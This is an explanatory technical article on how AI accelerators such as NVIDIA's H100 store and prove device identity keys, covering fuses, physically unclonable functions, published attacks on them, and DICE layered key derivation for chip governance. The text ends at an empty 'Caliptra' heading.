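# Cryptographic device identity keys and attestation certificates in AI accelerators

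## Keys, certificates and what a chip can prove about itself

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), and the best-documented example for this topic is NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022. An accelerator can contain a device identity key, which is a long-lived secret number, unique to the chip, for which the maker has issued a certificate. When a remote computer queries the chip, the chip can use this number to compute an answer that a device without the key cannot imitate.

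Companies that rent accelerators in someone else's data centre want evidence that their data is going to a genuine chip. Governments that restrict the export of advanced chips would like to tell individual chips apart after the sale and notice when one goes missing. Both would rely on the same few cryptographic tools.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrecognisably different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for a large file. A hash of a chip's configuration or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) is called a measurement.

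Digital signatures need a pair of keys. In elliptic-curve schemes, the kind NVIDIA's GPUs use, the private key is a random whole number *d*. The public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a published curve. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but existing computers cannot feasibly compute *d* from *Q*. To sign a message, the holder combines *d* with the message's hash. Anyone who has *Q*, the message and the signature can then check, without learning *d*, that the signer knew *d* and that nobody has altered the message since.

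Anyone can generate a key pair, so a public key alone doesn't show who holds the matching private key. To link a key to its holder, a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate, a short document containing the public key and a description of the holder, such as a GPU's model and serial number. Large makers rarely use their root key to sign every chip's certificate. Instead, a root CA certifies intermediate CAs, which certify the chips or further intermediates. The verifier (the party or program checking the chip) follows this certificate chain up to a root it already trusts.

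The verifier needs its own copy of that root. An attacker could create a fake root, two intermediates and a chip certificate in a few seconds, and every signature in the chain would be mathematically valid. Only comparing the fake root with the verifier's own copy would expose the fraud. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force framework by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, therefore requires the verifier's store of trusted roots to resist tampering. It also has the verifier check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, meaning declared that nobody should accept it any longer.

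### One challenge and one answer

Suppose a verifier in London wants to check a GPU in Oslo. It generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it over the network. The GPU puts the nonce into a message, signs the message with its private key, and returns the signature together with its certificate chain. The verifier now confirms that the chain leads to its own copy of the maker's root, that no issuer has revoked a certificate along the way, that the signature matches the public key in the last certificate, and that the signed nonce is the one it sent a moment ago. (In practice the device identity key usually certifies an attestation key, which the chip creates at boot, and the attestation key signs the answer. This adds a link to the chain and leaves the logic as it was.)

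An impostor could try easier methods, such as copying the GPU's serial number or certificate chain, but neither proves a device's identity. Anyone who has read the serial number printed on the GPU's package can repeat it. The certificate chain is public, and a copy is useless to a device that cannot sign with the matching private key.

Replaying an old answer fails because it contains the nonce from an earlier challenge. If nonces are 256 bits long, an impostor who has recorded a trillion genuine answers has about one chance in 10^65 that any of them matches the next challenge. The nonces must also be unpredictable, since an owner who could guess next month's challenges could have the chip sign them all today and then ship the chip elsewhere.

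Methods that identify a chip without keys also need fresh challenges. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences that show up when its parts race to update a shared counter. They point out that if the fingerprint were fixed, an owner could save the chip's first response, move the chip and keep resending the saved response. Their scheme therefore sends a new random seed each time, and the fingerprint depends on the seed.

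### Four claims behind one valid answer

After a successful check it is tempting to conclude that "our GPU in Oslo is genuine and running properly". That short sentence runs together four claims:

- the answer came from a holder of a certified key;
- the key belongs to a particular registered chip;
- that chip runs approved firmware;
- that chip is the device in front of the verifier, the one in the Oslo rack.

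A signature with a valid chain supports the claim about the key's holder by itself. It supports none of the others without help.

The "holder" of a private key is anything that can calculate with it, which is normally the chip but could be an ordinary computer with a stolen copy. Only the maker's assurance that the key exists nowhere else ties it to a piece of hardware. Birkholz and colleagues call such an assurance an endorsement, and their example is a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half only the device's hardware knows. The truth of the assurance depends on how the factory handled the key and how well the chip guards it, and a signature made with the key contains no evidence about either.

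To connect the key with a particular registered chip, the verifier needs a register that pairs each public key with a chip, and perhaps with its owner and site. Each pairing has to be recorded when someone has the chip in hand. A manufacturer's certificate does not replace this register. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network. Checking the manufacturer's certificate would not be enough, because every healthy laptop from that manufacturer would pass. A regulator counting H100s has the same problem, because a genuine H100 from another shipment also has a valid certificate.

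The attestation report describes the chip's firmware in a signed list of measurements that also contains the verifier's nonce. The verifier compares these measurements with the reference measurements, the maker's own signed list of correct values. A chip with outdated or forbidden firmware can produce a valid signature over a report that should fail this comparison, so a verifier that checks only the signature learns nothing about the firmware. A valid signature also doesn't make the measurements true, because they depend on the code that took them, which earlier code must measure in turn. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. A corrupted bootloader could report any kernel hash, and only the earlier measurement of the bootloader would reveal the corruption. The chain begins with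 the root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that the verifier must trust because no earlier component checks them.

The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. The measurements in the report may date from the last boot, which could have been weeks earlier.

The signed message doesn't prove that it came from the device in front of the verifier, because nothing in it identifies a rack or a city. Even an inspector standing beside the server has little advantage over a remote verifier, since the answer still arrives through the owner's cables and software, which may have relayed it from a genuine chip elsewhere. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls attestation "location-oblivious" for this reason, and proposes pairing the chip's report with a second statement, signed by a security chip that the cloud provider has certified as part of its own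 data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) instead tries to recognise both the GPU and its place in the network from timing measurements, without a manufacturer's key. Other proposals measure how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the request comes from at most 150 kilometres away. This limits the distance to whatever holds the key, but doesn't show where the chip is if the key has left it.

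### Two adversaries

How far to trust these keys and certificates depends on who might be cheating. NVIDIA designed its scheme for cloud customers who want to attach a GPU to a confidential virtual machine, one whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operator can't read it. The danger is a dishonest host or a remote impostor, such as a program that pretends to be a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the host may control the operating system and boot firmware, read and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, and remove the card from the machine. It excludes attacks that open the chip's package to probe the wiring inside, on the grounds that the dense, layered packaging of modern GPUs makes them difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

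NVIDIA sets much the same limit on the physical attacks it covers. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping with a device clipped onto a data bus, and list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

A cloud customer can usually accept this, because the operator has a reputation to lose and keeps strangers away from the machines. But it means relying on the operator's conduct, which the cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users of confidential virtual machines still have to trust the place where the hardware stands and the people who run it. A recent attack took signing keys from protected processors with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. *Attestable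 Audit* (2026) concludes from this attack that a party with a reason to cheat should not also have physical access to the machine.

Chip governance breaks that rule because the party under scrutiny is the owner, who keeps the chip in a private building for years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including a company evading a regulation. It also warns that makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes planning for attackers up to and possibly including states. The risk of destroying a chip matters a great deal in the cloud case, but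 less to someone who owns thousands and can ruin a few for practice.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these owners by their resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups could add selective physical attacks, such as using commercially available equipment to read secrets from a chip's power consumption. States have laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it. Ansari thinks imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and groups, and leaves traces that an inspector can find when a state cheats. On this view, even a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time. This is reassuring about an owner who wants to hide a whole data centre, but less so about one who needs only a few keys.

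*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the case where one side of a treaty between rival states does not trust the chip's designer to generate the keys, or to refrain from misusing its authority to sign firmware updates.

*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", in the March 2026 committee text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might fold into its annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,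 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections, company declarations or chips that respond to location signals could satisfy the bill's verification requirement, but with the last option the regulator must know which chip is responding.

### From smart cards to the H100

The hostile owner is the older of the two adversaries. Smart cards, plastic cards with a small chip that keeps a secret, spread through banking and mobile telephony in the 1980s and 1990s. Their designers had to treat the cardholder as a possible thief, because a subscriber who could copy a telephone or television card could use the service without paying. Ansari notes that in smart cards and payment terminals, resistance to attacks that exploit power use and similar leaks has required extra chip area, electricity and design effort, which proposals for governing AI chips tend not to count.

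The trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip usually on the motherboard, brought the idea to personal computers. Its specification comes from an industry alliance that formed in 1999 and later became the Trusted Computing Group. A TPM holds a key that its maker can certify, and it signs measurements of the software that the computer has started. It depends on another component for those measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Some multiplayer games now use the TPM against cheating players, so it too is used to check the device's own owner.

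Processor makers meanwhile built protected areas into the main chip, among them Arm's TrustZone in 2004. Similar protection for accelerators came much later. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues survey 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators. They date the first formal study to 2018 and find that 41 of the designs have appeared since 2022. That first design, Graviton, called for changes to the GPU's command processor. According to Gu and colleagues, its inventors could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them.

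NVIDIA added encrypted firmware and countermeasures against deliberately induced faults in its Turing and Ampere generations. With Hopper, the generation of the H100, it added an on-chip root of trust and measurement of the firmware at boot. The H100 was the first GPU on sale with confidential computing. Early access began in July 2023, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates the announcement of general availability to 25 April 2024. Each H100 stores its device identity key in fuses, which are bits that the maker sets permanently during manufacture.

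## Storing a secret in the chip: fuses and physically unclonable functions

A factory prints every H100 with the same set of masks, so the dies start out with identical circuits and no keys. A key that differs from chip to chip must either be written into the die afterwards or computed by circuits on the die from tiny manufacturing irregularities. In both cases, the chip must be able to produce the same key after months without power.

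That rules out most kinds of memory. SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, loses its contents when the power goes off. Mask ROM keeps its contents, but they are part of the printed pattern, so they are the same in every chip. Flash memory could hold a different key in each chip, but it needs extra manufacturing steps. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, count eleven additional masks for one 90-nanometre process. Fuses are cheaper because the common modern types need no additional masks.

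### Fuses and antifuses

The simplest fuse is a thin strip of metal that a laser or a strong current breaks. The break is easy to see, sometimes with an ordinary optical microscope. In other designs the strip is polysilicon with a layer of silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts well. A strong current pushes the silicide towards one end, which raises the strip's resistance. In one published design it rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000. The chip can measure that difference reliably. Someone who has stripped away the layers above can also read the fuse with an electron microscope, which shows where the silicide is missing.

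An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor. In modern antifuses, the insulator is a patch of a transistor's oxide layer, which can be as thin as a nanometre. The chip stores a 1 by putting a high voltage, typically between 6 and 10.5 volts, across the oxide until it ruptures, and stores a 0 by leaving the oxide intact. The rupture is permanent, so a bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

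To read the cell, the chip applies a lower voltage to one side and weakly pulls the wire on the other side towards zero volts. If the oxide is intact, no current flows and the wire stays low, which counts as a 0. If the oxide has ruptured, current gets through and raises the voltage on the wire, which counts as a 1.

The chip must read some fuses right after power-on, before any software runs, because they can control which processor cores start and whether the debugging port works. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes how this works in the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller whose fuses outsiders have studied closely. A small fixed circuit reads the security settings early in the reset process. Very close to each critical reading, it also reads a word with a known value. If the power supply falters, the known word should come out wrong, and the circuit can reject the reading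 beside it.

Many fused values are not secret. NVIDIA's BlueField network processors, for example, have fuses that hold the hash of a public key, which the chip uses to check firmware. Anyone may know that hash, but nobody should be able to change it. A device identity key must be unreadable as well as unchangeable, so the designer has to isolate it from nearly everything else on the chip. The designer can wire the key fuses only to a single security engine, or have early boot code set a lock that holds until the next reset. The RP2350 uses locks, with separate permissions for each page of 64 words. With either method, the engine calculates with the key and releases only results, such as signatures or the further keys it derives for each layer of firmware, so a flaw in the driver or operating system does not expose the key.

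### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on differences between chips that the factory cannot control. The most familiar kind uses SRAM. Each SRAM cell has two stable states and settles into one of them when the power comes on. Slight differences between the cell's transistors usually determine which one, so most cells start with the same value every time. A few thousand cells give a pattern that no other chip shares. The chip can derive a key from this pattern at power-on and erase the key after use, and no memory contains the key while the power is off.

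Some cells are nearly balanced and start differently from one day to the next. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, measured this on 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers. They compared later patterns from each board with a reference pattern taken at 25 °C. About 4% of the bits differed at the same temperature. At 50 °C, 5.4% differed for one model and 7.7% for the other, and the worst single reading was 11.4%. The patterns of two different chips should differ in about half their bits, so even the worst reading can be clearly matched to its chip.

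The chip normally hashes the pattern to get the key, however, so a single wrong bit produces the wrong key. The usual remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which combines an error-correcting code with some stored helper data. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, which can be illustrated with seven bits. The seven-bit Hamming code uses 16 of the 128 possible strings as codewords, and any two codewords differ in at least three places. A codeword with one wrong bit is therefore still closer to the original than to any other codeword. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

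| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Pattern at the factory, *Y* | 1011010 |
| Codeword chosen at random, *C* | 0110011 |
| Helper data, *W* = *Y* XOR *C* | 1101001 |
| Pattern years later, *Y′*, with the fifth bit wrong | 1011110 |
| *Y′* XOR *W* | 0110111 |
| Nearest codeword | 0110011 |
| Nearest codeword XOR *W* | 1011010 |

The last line is the factory pattern again. The chip needs to store only *W*, which can be kept in ordinary memory that anyone can read. But knowing *W* reduces the number of patterns an attacker must consider from 128 to 16, one for each codeword. Seven cells thus provide at most four secret bits, and a 128-bit key would take at least 32 blocks of seven cells.

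This small code would fail in practice. If each bit is independently wrong 5% of the time, a block has two or more errors, which the code cannot repair, about 4.4% of the time. All 32 blocks then come out right on fewer than a quarter of power-ups. Designers can use a stronger code and more cells. Pham and colleagues mention a scheme that gets a 128-bit key from 1,024 SRAM bits and fails at most once in a billion attempts, even if 15% of the bits are wrong. They instead switched each chip on and off up to 300 times, kept the 128 steadiest cells out of each block of 1,216, and found that a code that corrects one error was enough. They then hash the result into 256 bits and split these into two keys. Hashing cannot add secrecy, so the two keys together have at most the 128 bits of secrecy that the 128 cells can hold.

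Real errors are also not independent. *DUFT* (2026), a scheme for authenticating devices by their SRAM, bases the strength of its error-correcting code on the measured average and spread of the errors instead of a rate per bit. One microcontroller in its tests needed more than twice as much correction as another for the same number of cells. Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that errors also depend on how far the temperature is from the one at which the factory took the reference pattern. The cells also age. An accelerator maker would have to allow for all of this over years of service, whereas a blown fuse needs much less attention.

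### Injected from outside or generated on the die

Fuses can store a secret from any source. In the injection method, factory equipment generates the secret and writes it into the chip's fuses. The maker can thoroughly test one random number generator and use it for millions of chips. But anyone who recorded the secret on its way to the chip can impersonate the chip without physical access to it.

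With on-die generation, a random number generator on the chip produces the secret, and the chip stores it by blowing its own fuses. Only the public key has to leave the chip, so a recording of the factory's network traffic would not reveal the private key. However, the maker must trust a small generator that it can hardly test on every die. If the generator is faulty, the keys may be guessable, and the certificates would still look normal.

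Many designs fall in between. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip's read-only code uses a secret seed from the fuses to produce a certificate request. The private key therefore never has to leave the chip. But if factory equipment supplied the seed, anyone with a copy of it can derive the same key.

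Nobody supplies the secret in a PUF, but the factory may still be able to learn it, depending on how it takes the reference pattern. Pham and colleagues collect the power-up patterns from each chip and select the stable cells on a server, so for a time the server has everything it needs to compute the key. Zeinzinger and colleagues describe a stricter procedure in which the factory destroys the reference pattern after producing the helper data. A chip that made its own helper data would not have to reveal the pattern at all. The chip's certificate does not show how the secret originated or how the factory handled it.

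### What is public about the H100

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns the H100's device identity key into fuses during manufacturing, and only SEC2, a small processor within the GPU designed for confidential computing, can read them. They pieced this together from NVIDIA's patents, its other publications and the traffic between its drivers and the GPU. They could not observe SEC2 directly because its firmware is closed, so the claim of exclusive access comes from documents, not a test.

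The documents also conflict about which processor handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, but its engineers named another processor, the FSP, in a 2023 talk. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That view is reasonable for a cloud customer but less so for someone who wants to know how hard the key would be to extract, because every circuit that can reach the key is another place to attack.

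NVIDIA has not published a specification of the key fuses, so outsiders do not know whether they are antifuses or silicide fuses, whether they hold the private key or a seed for it, or whether other circuits encrypt the contents. Nor is it clear whether the secret was generated on the die or in factory equipment, since "burned in during manufacturing" fits both. NVIDIA documents a little more for its BlueField-3 network processor. According to its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory provisions a device certificate and stores it in write-protected memory, but the certificate's location does not show where the private key came from.

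### Reading antifuses under an ion beam

Makers of antifuse memory long advertised it as a safe place for keys. Synopsys, whose design Raspberry Pi used in the RP2350, called the state of a bit "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. The claim had some basis, because the damage to a ruptured oxide is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show. A transmission electron microscope can show it, but the laboratory must first cut a thin slice for each bit or short row of bits. One laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 per slice, and they estimated that reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

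In August 2024, Raspberry Pi publicly tested the advertised security of the RP2350's antifuses by offering $10,000 to the first person who could retrieve a secret from them within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip, and paid the full $20,000 for each.

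Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive submitted one of the four. They read the cells with a focused ion beam, which chip laboratories use to look for manufacturing faults. Conducting cells look brighter under the beam, so the attacker does not need to see the hole in the oxide, but the process destroys the chip. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Their white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), gives a university's rental price of about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator. It estimates one to two weeks of preparatory work on blank chips, then one or two days for each chip that contains a wanted key.

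The method reads neighbouring cells in pairs because they share a contact, so a bright spot means only that at least one of the two contains a 1. Other data in the neighbouring cells would partly hide a key. In many RP2350 products, however, a page probably contains one key and is otherwise blank, in which case the merged image shows the whole key. The team read 2,048 pairs in about an hour.

Raspberry Pi recommends exploiting the same gap by storing the opposite of each bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every pair looks bright. Zonenberg and colleagues expect an attacker could get around this by disconnecting one row of cells with the ion beam, though they had not tried it. They have more confidence in encrypting the fuse contents with circuits outside the memory. A fuse array is regular and easy to find on a die, but an attacker would have to locate an encryption circuit scattered among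 millions of similar gates and work out what it does.

Their broader advice is to avoid keeping valuable long-lived secrets in a chip, and to give each device its own key so that one extraction exposes one device. A device identity key is unique to its chip, so a cheat who wanted fifty keys would have to destroy at least fifty GPUs. But the key is long-lived by design, contrary to the first part of the advice, and an extracted key stays useful for as long as verifiers accept its certificate.

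It is unclear how far the result applies to the H100. The team wrote in the abstract of a 2025 talk at the Recon security conference that all products with the same Synopsys memory family on the same 40-nanometre process were very likely vulnerable. It expected the technique to apply widely, but had not tried other makers' antifuses or other processes. The H100 is made on a much newer process with smaller features, and may not contain antifuses. If it uses silicide fuses, an attacker would not need the ion-beam method, because an electron microscope can tell blown fuses from intact ones. The smaller features and complicated package would still make the attack harder, and nobody has published an estimate of its cost.

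The other three winners interfered with the running chip rather than attacking the fuse cells. Aedan Cullen disturbed the fuse memory's power supply as the chip read the fuses, which defeated the known-word check and left the chip running with its debugging port open. Marius Muench used a brief dip in the main supply voltage to start unapproved code. Kévin Courdesses did the same with a homemade laser system, which cost less than €1,000 according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Unapproved code can then try to read the secret through the chip's own circuits. The RP2350 has detectors for voltage disturbances, but Raspberry Pi later said it had overestimated them. Bypassing the access limits on fuses can thus cost far less than attacking the memory cells directly.

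### Attacks on physically unclonable functions

An attacker has to obtain an SRAM PUF's pattern while the chip is running, or infer it, because an SRAM PUF that is switched off has no ruptured oxide to photograph.

Inference works best against what Pham and colleagues call strong PUFs, which produce responses to a large number of different challenges. In a well-known design, two signals race through a chain of 64 switches. The challenge sets the switches, and the response depends on which signal arrives first. There are 2^64 possible challenges, but about 65 hidden delay values determine all the responses. An attacker who collects enough responses can use machine learning on an ordinary computer to fit those values and predict the rest. SRAM patterns are weak PUFs, which have only one or a few responses. If the chip turns that response into a key and never releases the response, the attacker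 has no data to build a model from.

An attacker may still be able to read the secret directly. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that if the firmware does not overwrite the pattern after use, any program with access to that memory can copy it. Even erasing it may not be enough, because traces of charge or voltage can remain long enough for an attacker to use them, as *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes. The paper also describes attacks that place a probe on the chip's internal wires and pick up a secret as it travels. These attacks apply to both PUFs and fuses, since both have to send the secret over wires to the circuit that uses it.

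The helper data is another point of attack, and a design that is secure against someone who reads it may still fail against someone who changes it. An attacker who alters a few bits and observes whether the chip still produces its usual key may learn something about the hidden pattern. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) cites work by Becker showing that practical fuzzy extractors need separate analysis for such tampering. A maker can have the chip check the helper data for changes, but the check needs a reference value or key that the attacker cannot replace.

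Some PUFs, like antifuses, use damage to the gate oxide to set their values. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown*, a 2018 paper, proposes cells whose values depend partly on "soft" breakdown, a weaker form of damage that leaves no visible hole. It argues that soft breakdown is much harder to detect with an electron microscope than the full rupture in an antifuse, though a very resourceful attacker could still detect it. The ion-beam method of 2025 responds to whether a cell conducts rather than how the damage looks, so the advantage would need to be tested again against that method.

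### Changing fuses after the sale

Fuses can also fail because someone alters them. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that in November 2026 a developer permanently altered configuration fuses on already-sold cards with the GA100, an older NVIDIA die. Such fuses determine which parts of a die are active, and so help determine which model a chip appears to be. A verifier who identifies a chip by these settings can no longer assume that they are unchanged since the factory.

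The GA100 result did not involve reading out an H100 identity key, and being able to alter fuses does not make it easy to forge one. If an owner changes bits in a fused key, the key no longer matches the chip's certificate. To pass as another registered chip, the owner would first have to know that chip's secret and then write it over the old one. If bits can change only from 0 to 1, overwriting would be nearly impossible, because every 1 in the old secret would also have to be a 1 in the new one. For two random 256-bit secrets, the chance of that is about one in 10^32.

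## DICE: deriving a new key for each layer of firmware

An accelerator can use a key in its fuses to prove which chip it is, but that key stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs. A trusted platform module on a computer's motherboard can record the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group wrote the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard for components without access to such a module. A chip that follows DICE mixes a hash of each layer of firmware into the secret used to derive that layer's keys, so different firmware gets different keys.

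### The first step after power-on

The scheme starts from the unique device secret, a random value that usually sits in fuses. The DICE itself is a small piece of code or circuitry that runs at every reset, before any other firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives it exclusive access to the secret and sets out what it must do:

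1. It hashes the first measured code, meaning the code that will run immediately after it, such as a bootloader.
2. It combines the unique device secret with this hash, using a one-way function, to make a new secret.
3. It closes off access to the unique device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It writes the new secret to a place that only the first measured code can reach, and starts that code.

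A debug port lets an engineer inspect a chip's memory from outside, which could bypass these protections. The standard therefore requires that while the port is on, any attempt to read the unique device secret must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.

The maker can choose the one-way function, since a verifier sees only public keys and certificates. The function can hash the unique device secret and the code's hash together, or it can be HMAC, a standard way of hashing data with a secret key, with the unique device secret as the key. According to the Trusted Computing Group, HMAC gives as many bits of security as its output has, and a plain hash gives about half as many. With a 384-bit hash function, that is 384 bits for HMAC and roughly 192 for a plain hash. In either case, the keys can be no stronger than the device secret they come from, so a 128-bit secret limits the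 scheme to 128 bits of security.

### Repeating the step for each layer

The first measured code now does for the next layer what the DICE did for it, with its own secret in place of the unique device secret. Each later layer does the same:

*s*(*i*+1) = KDF(*s*(*i*), H(layer *i*+1))

Here *s*(0) is the unique device secret, and *s*(*i*) is the secret of layer *i*. H(layer *i*+1) is the hash of the next layer's code, to which the designer can add settings that affect how the code runs. KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function such as HMAC that makes a new secret out of an old one and some other data. *Attestation with a quantified trusted computing base*, a patent that summarises the Trusted Computing Group's specifications, describes the same dependence: each layer's secret is a function of its predecessor's secret and its own code. (The specifications call these secrets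 compound device identifiers, and they number the first measured code 0, where this formula has 1.)

A layer secret is also the seed for a key pair. In an elliptic-curve scheme, the chip expands *s*(*i*+1) into a private key *d* and computes the public key *Q* = *dG*. The same secret produces the same pair at every boot, so the chip doesn't have to store the pair while the power is off.

Layer *i* computes the next layer's secret and key pair, then uses its own private key to sign a certificate containing the next layer's public key and the hash of its code. It passes the secret, the keys and the certificate to the next layer, erases its own secret and private key or blocks access to them, and transfers control. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, specifies how to store such hashes in the extension fields of an X.509 certificate,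 the format that websites also use.

The certificate chain thus grows by one certificate for each layer. A verifier can follow the chain from the maker's root certificate, read the firmware hashes and compare them with the reference measurements. The top layer can't alter the hash in its own certificate, because the layer below signed that certificate and made the signing key inaccessible before the top layer started.

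### A worked example with three layers

Suppose a chip has a bootloader as layer 1, main firmware as layer 2 and a monitoring program as layer 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the key derivation function add the secret to the hash, square the sum and keep the remainder after division by 1,009. Anyone could reverse this function, so it would be useless in a real chip, but its output depends on both the secret and the hash, as a real function's would. The maker then replaces the main firmware with a patched version.

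| Layer | Hash before | Secret before | Hash after | Secret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device secret | – | 417 | – | 417 |
| 1. Bootloader | 158 | 682 | 158 | 682 |
| 2. Main firmware | 308 | 361 | 645 | 224 |
| 3. Monitoring program | 92 | 382 | 92 | 974 |

For example, (417 + 158)² = 330,625 leaves a remainder of 682, which is the bootloader's secret. After the patch, the bootloader keeps its secret and key pair, but the main firmware and the monitoring program get new ones, even though the monitoring program's code hasn't changed. Changing only the monitoring program would have changed only the last secret, while changing the bootloader would have changed all three. As Vlasceanu (2023) writes in slides for the Trusted Computing Group, a change in one layer changes the secrets of all subsequent layers.

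The same numbers apply if the new main firmware is malware. It receives 224 and the keys derived from it, along with a certificate containing the hash 645, which the verifier won't find among the reference measurements. To pass as the genuine firmware, it would need 361. It could easily compute 361 from 682 and the genuine firmware's hash, 308, which is public, but the bootloader erased 682 before starting the malware. Each layer must therefore erase its own secret before it starts the next.

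DICE doesn't stop the malware from running. Secure boot does that by having each stage check the maker's signature on the next and block code that fails. Many designs use both, and the certificates then record which of the maker's signed versions is running.

### An identity that survives updates

A chip's long-lived identity key must depend only on the unique device secret and on code that never changes. If the maker instead certified the key derived from the bootloader's secret, each security patch to the bootloader would produce a different key, which would not match the existing certificate. The maker would then have to certify every updated chip again, and a regulator's register of public keys would be out of date.

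One way to do this is to put the first measured code in read-only memory or fuses. Another is to derive the device identity key directly from the unique device secret, before any replaceable code enters the calculation. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which builds on the Trusted Computing Group's standard, classifies code in mask ROM as hardware because nobody can change it after manufacture. The drawback is that any bugs in that code can't be fixed.

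The Trusted Computing Group therefore also allows a DICE that its maker can update through a secure process. Nothing measures the DICE itself, so such an update normally leaves all the keys unchanged. But the verifier then has to trust the update process completely, which is a lot to ask of a state that distrusts the chip's designer. Someone who controlled the process could install a version that copies out the unique device secret without changing any hash or certificate.

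### The chain in a ConnectX-8 network adapter

NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 is a network adapter that uses DICE. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its chain has six levels of certificates:

| Level | Origin | Role in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Included in the device image | Lead from the root to the adapter's own certificate |
| L4 | Written during manufacture into write-protected memory | Continues the chain to the individual adapter |
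| L5 | Created at boot | Contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware |
| L6 | Created at boot | Contains a hash of the runtime firmware; its private key signs the measurements |

L1 to L3 come with the device image, so they can't distinguish adapters that have the same image. The factory writes L4 separately, so it can identify an individual adapter. The adapter's root of trust and its privileged code create L5 and L6 at each boot and keep them in volatile memory.

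A verifier requests the chain over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the standard protocol for supplying a component's certificates and signed measurements. It checks the chain in the usual way, then uses the public key in L6 to check the signed measurements. If NVIDIA has updated only the runtime firmware, L5 should stay the same and L6 should change. If the first changeable firmware or the hardware configuration has changed, both should change. L5 combines those two in a single hash, so the verifier can't tell from an unexpected value which of them changed.

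ConnectX-8 follows an older draft of the standard and puts the hashes in a certificate field that the Trusted Computing Group now reserves for a different structure. A verifier that assumes the field's current meaning could misread a genuine certificate. The newer ConnectX-9 has the same six levels but puts the hashes in another field.

Customers can add their own certificate chains to these adapters, in separate slots. Operators of large data centres want to do this on all their hardware so that they can identify a device without depending on its maker's certificate. So far, each maker has required a different procedure. In its programme notes for an October 2026 industry summit, CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a common method presented by engineers from Google and AMD. The device would generate a new key pair and sign a certificate request that ties the pair to the device's existing identity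 and measured firmware.

### Caliptra

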